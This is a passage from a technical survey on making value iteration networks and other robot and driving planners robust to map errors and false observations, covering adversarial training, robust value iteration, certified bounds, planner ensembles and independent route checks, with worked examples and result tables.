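| 40×40 | 95.67% | 705 s | 7,163 s |
| 70×70 | 93.02% | 982 s | 14,687 s |
| 100×100 | 93.89% | 1,456 s | 32,259 s |

Chen and colleagues give 93.89% as the lowest precision, but their results for 70×70 maps are lower. Overall, they report a precision of 95.50% for training with one barrier, 96.54% for training with many, and 83.67% for gradient regularisation, which penalises a network for reacting strongly to small input changes. Training with one barrier protected the network almost as well as training with many, and on the largest maps it took less than a twentieth of the time. The barriers all lie across the same band of the map, which may be why learning to get round one helped with the rest. Most of the remaining failures came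 from barriers placed where the band was already crowded with obstacles.

The study is weak evidence about VINs. The A3C agent perceives only its surroundings and is trained and tested on the same map, with the barrier in a different place for the test, whereas a VIN takes the whole map as input and has to plan on maps that were not in its training data. The barriers were also real obstacles that the agent could go around, so it never had to ignore a false reading. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because no baseline agent trained for equally long without a barrier.

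Adversarial training can also ruin an agent's performance. Zhang and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, to train a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and falsified its observations during training. The table gives the average reward per run.

| Training | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,168 | 734 |
| False observations in half of the steps | 174 | 42 |
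| False observations in every step | 6 | 4 |
| Penalty for changed actions | 3,704 | 1,224 |

Training used a weaker attack than the strongest one in the test. That may partly explain the poor protection, but it doesn't explain why performance collapsed when nobody was attacking. An agent that learns by trial and error gathers its own training data, so if false observations keep making it fall, it sees little successful walking.

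Their alternative, shown in the last row, trains on ordinary runs but adds a penalty if the agent's choice of action would change anywhere within a set of slightly altered observations. A map planner could use the same penalty if the set contains only false readings and no real changes.

To avoid such damage, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, use a driving planner that generates its movements step by step and a model that predicts what other vehicles will do. They first hold the planner fixed and train the prediction model to make a few of those vehicles attack, for instance by cutting in. Then they hold the attackers fixed and train the planner against them. They train the two separately because training both at once is unstable.

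To keep the planner from becoming too cautious in normal traffic, they limit how far its behaviour may move from the original. They also score it by regret, which is how much worse it does than the original planner under the same attack. If an attack makes a bad outcome unavoidable, both planners do badly and the regret is small, so training puts little pressure on the planner to become more cautious everywhere. Regret serves much the same purpose as excess cost, but it compares the planner with the original one instead of an exact one.

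The resulting planner reportedly performs competitively in simulation on two driving benchmarks, nuPlan and InterPlan, in both normal and difficult traffic. The attacking vehicles are real changes in the environment, so the planner should react to them. The results don't show how it would react to a vehicle that isn't there.

### Robust value iteration

Instead of learning from altered maps, a planner can take the possible errors into account while it plans. Robust value iteration gives each state $s$ an uncertainty set $\mathcal U_s$, which contains every combination of rewards and transition probabilities that the planner considers possible there. Its update is

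$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_a\;\min_{(R,P)\in\,\mathcal U_s}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_n(s')\Big].$$

For each action, the planner computes the worst score the set allows, then takes the action whose worst score is highest.

Suppose a robot at a junction can reach its goal in 4 steps through a doorway or in 7 along an open corridor. Each step has a reward of −1, with no discounting. The map shows the doorway as open, but the door may be stiff. Each attempt to enter succeeds with some probability $p$ between 0.2 and 1, and a failed attempt leaves the robot in front of the door.

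Let $J$ be the expected cost from the cell in front of the door. Each attempt costs 1, and 2 further steps remain once the robot is in the doorway, so

$$J = 1 + 2p + (1-p)J, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad J = 2+\frac1p .$$

Including the step of 1 from the junction, the doorway route costs 4 if the door opens easily and 8 in the worst case. The corridor route costs 7. Ordinary value iteration treats the map as correct, so it uses the cost of 4 and chooses the doorway. Robust value iteration uses the worst-case cost of 8 and chooses the corridor.

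The corridor takes 3 more steps than the doorway if the door is fine, and only 1 fewer if the door is as stiff as possible. If those are the only two cases and the door is stiff with probability $q$, the doorway takes $4+4q$ steps on average, so the corridor is better on average only if $q$ exceeds 75%. The robust planner takes the corridor whatever $q$ is, because it compares the routes only by their worst cases.

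In return, it guarantees that the robot's expected reward will be no lower than the planned worst case, provided the set contains the real rewards and transitions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extends this guarantee to sets built from data. If such a set contains the real rewards and transitions with a probability of 95%, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. He also proves that the robust update shrinks differences between starting values by at least the factor $\gamma$, just as the ordinary update does. The version above treats the actions in a state as independent of one another. If the same unknown affects several of them, the best policy may have to choose between them at random.

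Finding the worst case can take a lot of computing. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the robust update as sometimes too slow for practical use. But when each reward has a separate error margin, the worst case is easy to find, because the planner can run ordinary value iteration with every reward set to the lowest value in its range.

Adding the same margin to every step achieves very little, because it only widens the gap between a shorter and a longer route. The choice between them can change only if the map is less reliable in some places than in others. A VIN would need an extra map layer to represent these differences in reliability.

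### When map errors are linked

The robust update finds the worst case for each state separately. That is valid if the uncertainty is rectangular, meaning that any possible values in one state can occur together with any possible values in another. Grand-Clément suggests checking that no unknown quantity affects the transitions of two different states.

In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) object that assuming errors in different places are independent lets everything go wrong at once, which rarely happens. Suppose a robot's map may be shifted one cell east or west, and a corridor of 10 steps, each costing 1, has two narrow places. The robot scrapes the wall at the first if the map is shifted east and at the second if it is shifted west. Each scrape costs 5. The map cannot be shifted both ways, so the corridor costs at most 15. A planner that treats the two places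 as independent counts both scrapes, for a total of 20, and takes an open route that costs 17 instead.

Linked errors make the plan too cautious when the link rules out the worst case the planner assumes. If a fault instead makes both places worse together, the cost of 20 can occur and the planner should account for it.

Mannor and colleagues propose a limit $D$ on how many times the world may depart from the planner's best estimate. The planner then keeps a separate value for each number $d$ of departures that are still possible:

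$$V_{n+1}(s,d)=\max_a\min\Big\{Q_n(s,a,d),\;\min_{(R,P)\in\,\mathcal U_s}Q_n^{R,P}(s,a,d-1)\Big\}.$$

$Q_n$ uses the best estimates and leaves $d$ unchanged. $Q_n^{R,P}$ uses the altered rewards and transitions, which uses up one departure. When $d$ is 0, only the best estimates remain. With $D=1$, the planner in the example counts one scrape, values the corridor at 15, and takes it.

They also calculate how large $D$ has to be. If each of the 784 cells on a 28×28 map is wrong independently with probability 1%, their formula gives a 99% probability that no more than 18 are wrong. Protecting against 18 errors is far less cautious than protecting against 784. But one sheet of glass can hide a whole row of cells from the sensor, and a limit that assumes independent errors would then be too low.

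The update with $d$ suits a robot that notices each departure as it happens, for instance by bumping into something. If the wrong cells are fixed beforehand and the robot must commit to a policy without learning about them, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method probably does not exist. The problem is tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. This easier case covers a standard VIN, which represents obstacles through rewards, but finding the policy requires solving a convex optimisation problem, not repeating a local update in the network's layers.

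Other work has looked for a compromise. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) notes that independent sets are especially conservative when the transitions of many states depend on a few common factors, as they do in many applications. But repeated updates rely on independence, because sets without it have no robust update that steadily shrinks errors, according to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025). *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) investigates exactly which sets still allow a solution by such updates.

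### Uncertain models and false observations

Robust value iteration deals with uncertainty about the world, not with false observations. Researchers use the word "robust" for both, but *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* warns against confusing them.

For false observations, Zhang and colleagues define a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the robot is in state $s$, an adversary shows it some state $\hat s$ from an allowed set $B(s)$. The robot picks its action for $\hat s$, but the world moves on from $s$. If the robot follows a fixed policy $\pi$, its value under the worst adversary satisfies

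$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big].$$

The minimum is now over what the robot sees, while $P$ and $R$ stay correct. Applying this update repeatedly converges, so one can calculate how much an adversary can worsen a given policy's performance.

Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, two actions and $\gamma=0.99$. Action 2 earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and action 1 earns the same reward in the other two. A robot that sees its state correctly can earn 100 in total from any state. If an adversary can show this robot any state, it can make the robot pick the wrong action every time and earn nothing. A robot that chooses by coin toss earns 50 on average with or without the adversary, because it ignores what it sees. Always taking action 1 earns 100 from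 the second and third states but nothing from the first. In this example no policy is best in every state, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has one that is.

They also bound the loss for policies that react only slightly to false observations. If no allowed observation shifts the robot's action probabilities by more than $\tau$ (in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1), the loss is at most

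$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\,\tau ,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor in front of $\tau$ is 19,802 for rewards of up to 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, no loss can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if $\tau$ is below about 0.005. It justifies the penalty for changed actions in principle but says little about any particular network.

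A false reading on a map is a false observation, but the planner can also treat the real map as an unknown member of a set of maps around the one it received. Robust value iteration can then account for the error. This doesn't work when the robot is wrong about its own position, because it reads its move from the wrong cell even if the real map is in the set.

### What a certified bound guarantees

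Verification methods try to prove that no harmful alteration exists, which an incomplete search cannot do. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a network verified robust for an input if no alteration within a given set can change its decision. The guarantee covers only that input and that set, and it doesn't ensure that the decision is good. For example, a network that drives at a doorway whether or not a crate stands there could pass.

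A complete method always determines whether a network is robust. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that exact verification is NP-complete and too slow to run on a moving robot, so it uses looser bounds that are faster to compute. A method that uses these bounds is sound but not complete. Any network it certifies as robust is robust, but it may fail to reach an answer.

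Interval bound propagation is a simple method that replaces each input with a range and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each later number can take. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to radio communication. If the lowest possible score of the best action is above the highest possible score of every other action, no error within the input ranges can change the decision. When the score ranges overlap, an agent can still pick the action with the highest lower bound, a rule that *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) describes. This amounts to planning for the worst case in the final step.

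The ranges can become too wide because the method treats numbers that depend on the same input as if they varied independently. Suppose two moves lead to the same corridor, whose cost is uncertain by 0.5 either way. The total cost is between 3.5 and 4.5 for the first move and between 4.1 and 5.1 for the second. The ranges overlap, so the method cannot certify the choice, although the first move's total is 0.6 lower whatever the corridor costs.

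In a VIN, this loss of information can grow with every update. For example, in the left of two neighbouring cells, the winning channel might add 0.6 times the right cell's value to 0.6 times the left cell's. In the right cell, it might subtract 0.6 times the left cell's value from 0.6 times the right cell's. If the same channels keep winning, these contributions partly cancel, and 20 updates shrink any error in the two values to less than 4% of its original size. Interval bounds don't account for the cancellation, so each update widens them by a factor equal to the gain, here 1.2, and after 20 updates they are 38 times as wide as they began.

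Filters without negative weights avoid this problem. With these filters, lower rewards always mean lower values, so the lower bound on each value is the value on the map with every reward at its lowest. Robust value iteration computes the same quantity. But the bounds still allow every cell to be wrong at once, and comparisons between moves can still fail as they did in the corridor example.

Certificates exist for some trained agents. Zhang and colleagues used their penalty to train agents to play Atari games, then calculated the share of moves that would stay the same under any change of up to one brightness level per pixel.

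| Game | Certified moves | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,678 |

In RoadRunner, the method certified fewer than half of the moves, yet the attack did no measurable harm, so a missing certificate is not evidence of a weakness. Certifying every move in a run of Pong guarantees the score of that run, but Zhang and colleagues think the reward cannot be guaranteed for most tasks because the environment is too complex.

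Nobody appears to have published certified bounds for a value iteration network. For one or two wrong cells, the exhaustive test described earlier can be used instead. A VIN calculates values for the whole map at once, so one run per altered map is enough to check every move along a route. Three wrong cells on a 28×28 map would take about 80 million runs. With more wrong cells, exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical, and a proof would need bounds that remain tight through all $K$ updates.

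## Planner ensembles and independent checks

Adversarial training and robust value iteration both aim to make a single planner work despite map errors. A designer can instead combine several planners or check the planned route with a separate method. The extra planners or the check help only if they tend to be right when the original planner is wrong.

A planner ensemble can consist of several networks with different weights that plan on the same map. The networks may correct one another's planning errors, but a phantom obstacle on the map affects all of them. An ensemble can also run one planner on several estimates of the map, which helps when the sensor data fit more than one layout. A third option is for different kinds of planner to use different sensors, so that a fault in one sensor affects only one planner.

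### Combining the answers

An ensemble needs a rule for turning several answers into one move. Suppose three planners score two moves as follows:

| | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 10 | 10 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Detour | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In a vote, going straight on wins by two to one. The average and the lowest score both favour the detour, and a rule that stops the robot whenever the planners disagree would stop it here. If planner C has detected a wall that the others missed, following the vote causes a collision. If C has reacted to an obstacle that isn't there, the vote is right, and the other rules either lose 2 points or stop the robot unnecessarily.

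Voting discards information about how bad a move might be, and averaging allows one extreme score to outweigh all the others. Taking the lowest score for each move is a small version of robust value iteration in which the ensemble members' scores form the uncertainty set. This method protects the robot only if at least one member doesn't overrate the move.

Averaging routes can also produce one that no planner proposed. If a pillar stands between the robot and its goal, one planner may pass two cells to the left of it and another two cells to the right. Both routes are good, but their average runs straight through the pillar. Averaging the scores of each move avoids this. If one planner scores left 9, right 7 and straight on −10, and the other scores left 7, right 9 and straight on −10, the averages are 8, 8 and −10. Left and right are then tied, so the robot has to pick one side and keep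 to it.

An ensemble of VINs has to average the networks' outputs after the final layer, because the third channel of one network may represent something unrelated to the third channel of another.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, compared several of these rules on recorded drives. Each member of their ensemble estimated how likely a human driver would be to follow a given path. The table shows how far the chosen path ended from the human driver's actual position:

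| Rule | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 8.22 m | 8.91 m |
| Highest likelihood from any member | 7.92 m | 8.39 m |
| Average log-likelihood | 7.62 m | 8.19 m |
| Lowest likelihood from any member | 7.45 m | 8.09 m |

The lowest-value rule did best in both cities, with an error about 9% below that of a single network and slightly below that of averaging. These figures measure similarity to a human driver, not safety. All ensemble members received the same observations.

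### Errors that the members share

How much averaging helps depends on whether the members make the same errors. Let each of $n$ estimates have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and let the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big).$$

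With uncorrelated errors, five members reduce the variance by 80%. With $\rho=0.8$, they reduce it by only 16%, and the typical size of the error (the standard deviation) by 8%. At that correlation, adding more members can never reduce the variance by more than 20%. Two members with a correlation of 0.2 reduce it by 40%, so adding one planner whose errors are weakly correlated with the first's can help more than adding any number of near-copies.

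A shared map easily produces such a correlation. If 80% of the variance comes from errors in the map and 20% from differences between the trained networks, $\rho$ is 0.8. The formula also covers only errors that average to zero. If a sensor always misses glass doors, the resulting error is the same for every member, and averaging does not reduce it.

Voting also can't correct mistakes that the planners share. If three planners each choose a wrong move 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. If all their mistakes come from the same faulty map, all three make the same wrong move together, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

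An attack on one network may also work on another that the attacker has never examined. Networks trained on the same maps to copy the same exact planner may learn similar flaws. The 2017 method for placing obstacles doesn't use the network's weights, so it would pick the same cells for every VIN that plans the same route. Li and colleagues list 29 attacks on visual perception and class nine as black-box attacks, which don't require access to the network's internals. They also note that many systems share image encoders such as CLIP, so a weakness in the encoder affects every system built on it. Five planners that share an encoder would all receive the same corrupted features. No one has measured how often an obstacle that defeats one VIN also defeats another.

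### The double-estimator VIN

The closest thing to an ensemble of VINs is the network that Jin, Lan and colleagues (2021) describe in *Value Iteration Networks with Double Estimator for Planetary Rover Path Planning*. Their aim was to reduce the upward bias that comes from taking the maximum of noisy scores. The network has two sets of filters, which produce two scores, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, for every move. At each update, one set picks the move and the other supplies its value:

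$$V_A(s)=Q_A\big(s,\arg\max_a Q_B(s,a)\big),\qquad V_B(s)=Q_B\big(s,\arg\max_a Q_A(s,a)\big).$$

The cell's new value is a weighted average of the two, with weights that the network learns.

For example, suppose the moves left and right are both worth 5. Set A scores them 6 and 4, and set B scores them 4.5 and 5.5. An ordinary update with set A gives the cell 6. The double version takes the best move according to set B, which is right, and uses its score from set A, which is 4. It also takes the best move according to set A, which is left, and uses its score from set B, which is 4.5. With equal weights, the cell gets 4.25, so the estimate is now too low instead of too high. Jin and colleagues consider such underestimates an advantage because they keep training stable.

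This works because A and B are wrong about different moves. The double estimator doesn't protect against an error that affects both sets of filters. For example, if a wall missing from the map makes both sets score moving right 3 points higher, A gives it 7 and the other move 6, while B gives it 8.5 and the other move 4.5. Both now pick right, and the cell gets a value of 7.75.

Jin and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 maps of 28×28 cells and then tested it on larger ones, with and without brief further training on 100 large maps. They also used overhead images of the Apollo 17 landing site, where the networks had to infer which slopes were too steep. The success rates were as follows:

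| Test | VIN | Double-estimator VIN |
|---|---|---|
| 28×28 maps | 92.01% | 99.93% |
| 128×128 maps, no further training | 35.10% | 60.90% |
| 128×128 maps, further training | 49.01% | 88.66% |
| Lunar images, 32×32 | 95.17% | 99.85% |
| Lunar images, 64×64 | 78.57% | 98.19% |
| Lunar images, 128×128 | 59.79% | 89.82% |

These gains are large, but part of them may come from having more weights, because the comparison has no plain VIN with as many filters as the two sets together. The two sets also learn as parts of one network, so they are not independent planners. None of the experiments altered a map. Some errors on the lunar images may have come from misidentified obstacles, but the results don't separate those from planning errors.

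No published study appears to have tested an ensemble of value iteration networks (VINs) against map perturbations. It would not be hard to train five VINs from different random starting weights, add the same obstacles to each network's map, and record how often the networks fail together.

### Planning on several possible maps

Ensembles of maps are better studied. They suit robots that have seen only part of a building and have to guess the rest.

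The simplest way to use several predicted maps is to average them, but the average can show a layout that none of them contains. Suppose two maps each show a single doorway in the same wall, one at the north end and the other at the south end. In the average, both doorways are half occupied. If the planner treats half-occupied cells as blocked, there is no way through the wall, and if it treats them as free, there are two.

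*SCOPE* (2024) keeps more of the information by giving the planner two layers of costs, one from the average of many predicted maps and one from the spread between them. The paper notes that drawing enough samples takes a lot of time and memory, and offers a variant that estimates the uncertainty without sampling.

Georgakis, Bucher and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-driven Planner for Exploration and Navigation*, used four networks that predict the parts of an indoor map outside the camera's view. They trained all four on the same data, starting from different random weights. A search algorithm proposes up to ten paths to the goal. For each path, every member reports the highest probability of an obstacle in any cell along it. With $\mu$ as the average of these four numbers, $\sigma$ as their standard deviation and $d$ as the length of the path, the robot takes the path with the lowest

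$$\mu-0.1\,\sigma+0.5\,d .$$

Because of the minus sign, disagreement among members lowers a path's score, and the path with the lower score wins. If all four members give one path a 20% chance of being blocked, it scores 0.20 before length is counted. If two members give another path 0% and two give it 40%, it scores 0.18 and wins. A lowest-value rule would choose the first path. The bonus for disagreement makes sense for a robot that looks again as it moves, because the robot may learn which members were right.

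Georgakis and colleagues used the chosen paths to set short-term goals for DD-PPO, an existing navigation policy that does not use value iteration. They tested it in simulated buildings that were new to the system, including a set of routes at least 2.5 times as long as the straight line to the goal:

| System | Validation set | Test set | Winding routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO alone | 47.8% | 37.3% | 38.0% |
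| With planner, obstacle probability only | 43.8% | 36.3% | 42.3% |
| With planner, also path length | 48.9% | 37.5% | 43.0% |
| With planner, also disagreement | 49.8% | 40.8% | 45.7% |

The disagreement bonus therefore added between 0.9 and 3.3 points. Every version with the planner averaged four predicted maps, so the table doesn't show how four maps compare with one. A full step, including prediction and planning, took 0.37 seconds on a laptop.

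The robot received its exact position in the navigation tests. In separate exploration tests, adding noise to its position and movements cut the overlap between the predicted and the real map from 45.6% to 25.8%. For a competing system that corrected its position estimates, the overlap fell only from 35.0% to 33.0%. The four predictors could not correct the resulting errors because they all received the same displaced observations.

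Newer systems generate whole layouts. *Generative-Model Predictive Planning for Navigation in Partially Observable Environments* (Quilter, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to draw several local maps that fit what the robot has seen. The planner looks for short sequences of moves that work across these maps, and the robot takes one step before the process repeats with its new observations. *CogniPlan* (2025) also plans on several predicted layouts. Both report better navigation than the methods they compare with, but they address the unseen part of the map, so an obstacle that a sensor wrongly reports with full confidence will appear in every layout.

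### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between members could also trigger a stop or a request for help. Filos and colleagues built a system that measures the variance in the likelihoods its members assign to a path, and requests guidance from a human driver when the variance is too high.

In a VIN ensemble, comparing only the members' chosen moves would cause many false alarms on open floor, where moves often tie. A better signal is how far each member scores the chosen move below its own best move. In the three-planner example, the detour is at most 2 points below any member's best move, while going straight on is 28 points below C's.

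Agreement is no proof of safety, because members with the same wrong map can agree on a collision. Disagreement can also have little to do with danger, as Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, found with a simulated robot among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot planned with learned models that predict the results of its actions. Wang added a penalty for paths on which an ensemble of these models disagreed, and compared it with penalties based on other danger signals. Each collision rate comes from 200 runs:

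| Signal | No penalty | Small penalty | Large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past crashes | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Shortest distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The rise from 26% to 34% could partly be chance in a sample of this size, but the penalty clearly didn't help. Wang thinks this is because the models disagree where motion is hard to predict, and obstacles are often elsewhere. All the models may perfectly predict a drive into a plainly visible wall, and so agree with each other. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to a collision was only about 0.1. Wang suggests measuring how well any warning signal correlates with closeness to a collision before relying on it, and expects disagreement to work better where the robot can observe everything. The distance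 signal did so well because the laser readings were informative, and it would fail if they missed an obstacle.

An ensemble can still improve a monitor. In *Back on Track* (2026), a monitor uses five value networks to decide when a planner should correct a trained robot policy. Replacing the five with a single network lowered the success rate by 8.3 percentage points. However, the system is not a VIN, and the test did not isolate map errors.

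### Checking the proposed route

An independent check leaves the planner alone and examines its output. The value of a check depends mostly on the data it uses:

| Check | Misses if it uses the same wrong map | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collision check of the route | Obstacles missing from the map; needless detours | One lookup per cell; stops for phantom obstacles |
| Comparison with a classical planner | Obstacles missing from the map; detours round phantoms | One search per plan; rejects routes that rightly ignore a phantom |
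| Hand-designed local planner | Obstacles missing from the map | Runs throughout the drive; may stop short of the goal |

Computation is seldom the obstacle to using an ensemble or an independent check on a small grid. On a 28×28 map, a VIN with ten channels and 36 updates calculates about 282,000 scores, and an ensemble of five calculates about 1.4 million. A collision check of a 30-step route reads 30 cells. It would catch a route that passes through a marked wall, which is the typical failure of a fixed movement rule.

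Comparing the network's route with an exact classical planner's also shows whether it is less efficient than it could be. But if the robot already has a grid map, it could follow the classical planner's route instead. The comparison is more useful for networks that plan directly from images, although the classical planner then needs a separately built map. A difference between the routes may come from an error in the network's plan or in that map.

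A second sensor makes a check more independent, but it can increase either false stops or missed obstacles, depending on how the robot combines the reports. Suppose two sensors each miss 5% of obstacles and falsely report an obstacle in 2% of clear cases, with independent errors. If the robot stops when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses 0.25% of obstacles but stops falsely in 4% of clear cases. If it stops only when both report one, false stops fall to 0.04%, but it misses almost 10% of obstacles. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a camera and a laser may both miss glass. Even a low rate of false stops matters when a robot plans often. If it plans ten times a second and the check wrongly rejects one plan in 1,000, it stops falsely every 100 seconds on average.

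Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, measured the separate effects of a check and a second planner on simulated driving. They combined a rule-based planner with a learned one. A shared check rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds, assuming that other vehicles keep their current speed and direction. The system takes the better of the remaining paths and brakes hard if there are none. It drove 1,118 scenarios:

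| System | Collisions at fault | Scenarios scoring zero | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner with its own check | 25 | 35 | 92.18 |
| Learned planner with its own check | 25 | 32 | 92.96 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 | 92.82 |
| Rule-based planner, shared check | 17 | 28 | 92.37 |
| Learned planner, shared check | 15 | 23 | 93.37 |
| Both planners, shared check | 16 | 17 | 94.18 |

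Once the shared check was in place, the second planner prevented no further collisions, but it improved the driving by offering an acceptable path when the other planner had none. The shared check was stricter than the planners' own because it also worked at higher speeds and came with stronger brakes. Running both planners took 2.0 seconds of computation per scenario, compared with 1.7 for the learned planner alone and 1.4 for the rule-based one.

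The results also show that two quite different planners can fail at the same time much more often than chance would predict. The check rejected the rule-based path in 0.45% of the 166,806 time steps and the learned path in 0.37%. If these rejections were independent, both paths would have been rejected in about three steps. The check rejected both in 197 steps, roughly 70 times as many. Some of these situations were probably hard for any planner, and both planners used the same perception data. Each of the 197 steps triggered the emergency brake, but Le Large and colleagues don't report how many of those stops were unnecessary.

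They inspected the 16 remaining collisions. Four came from the shared forecast of other vehicles' movements or from perception noise, so no choice between the two planners could have prevented them. They attribute the other 12 to faults in the benchmark, such as scenarios that start in an unavoidable collision and ghost detections that the simulator treats as real.

Planners can differ in how they handle movement errors. In *Shift & Drift* (2026), a planner based on a diffusion model slowly drifted into oncoming traffic when the noise in its movements persisted over several seconds, while one trained by reinforcement learning stayed in its lane. Some designs therefore switch between types of planner. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a rule-based planner drives until all 15 of its proposals score zero, and then a learned policy takes over. *SAH-Drive* (2025) switches between rules and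 a diffusion model based on their scores and the kind of traffic scene. If both planners use the same wrong map, the scores used to switch between them are wrong too.

### Leaving local control to a hand-designed planner

In *Soft Value Iteration Networks for Planetary Rover Path Planning*, Pflueger, Agha and Sukhatme propose using two planners with different sensor data. A value iteration network plans the long route from satellite images, and an expert-designed local planner drives the rover using detailed images from the rover's cameras.

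To make this possible, they keep the network's movement rule fixed and train only the part that produces the reward map. The resulting values then refer to real places on the terrain, and any local planner can use them. They also replace the maximum in the update with a weighted average that favours the better moves:

$$V_{n+1}(s)=\sum_a Q_n(s,a)\,\frac{e^{Q_n(s,a)}}{\sum_i e^{Q_n(s,i)}} .$$

Soft value iteration averages the scores of all moves, giving higher scores more weight. This lets the network learn from every move instead of only the best one, but it also means that a map error affecting a worse move can change the value. For example, two moves with scores of 10 and 8 have a soft value of 9.76. If a phantom obstacle lowers the worse score to 3, that move loses almost all its weight and the value rises to 9.99. The same error would have no effect in exact value iteration, which uses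 only the best score.

For each point at the edge of the rover's view, the local planner subtracts the cost of reaching that point from the network's estimate of its value. Suppose the left exit costs 3 to reach and has a value of −20, while the right exit costs 6 and has a value of −16. The totals are −23 and −22, so the rover goes right. If its cameras reveal rocks that raise the cost on the right to 9, that total becomes −25 and the rover goes left instead.

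The cameras can correct an error in the satellite map only once the rover is close enough to see it, so the rover may still drive a long way towards a dead end. If the network's values keep directing the rover across a cliff that the local planner treats as impassable, the rover stays safe but may never reach its goal. If the local planner also took its obstacles from the satellite map, it would miss the same rocks as the network.

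The proposal has limited experimental support. On synthetic 32×32 maps of rocks, the soft network matched the example routes in about 90% of steps, compared with 70–75% for a version with the ordinary maximum. On images of the Curiosity rover's past drives on Mars, it matched about 50%, although Pflueger and colleagues had to stop training early and the rover had often left its route to examine rocks. When Jin and colleagues tested the soft average on 128×128 lunar images, the network using it succeeded in 63.23% of runs, only 3.4 percentage points more than a plain VIN. None of these experiments included the local planner, so they don't show how often it would compensate for a bad long-range plan or stop the rover unnecessarily.
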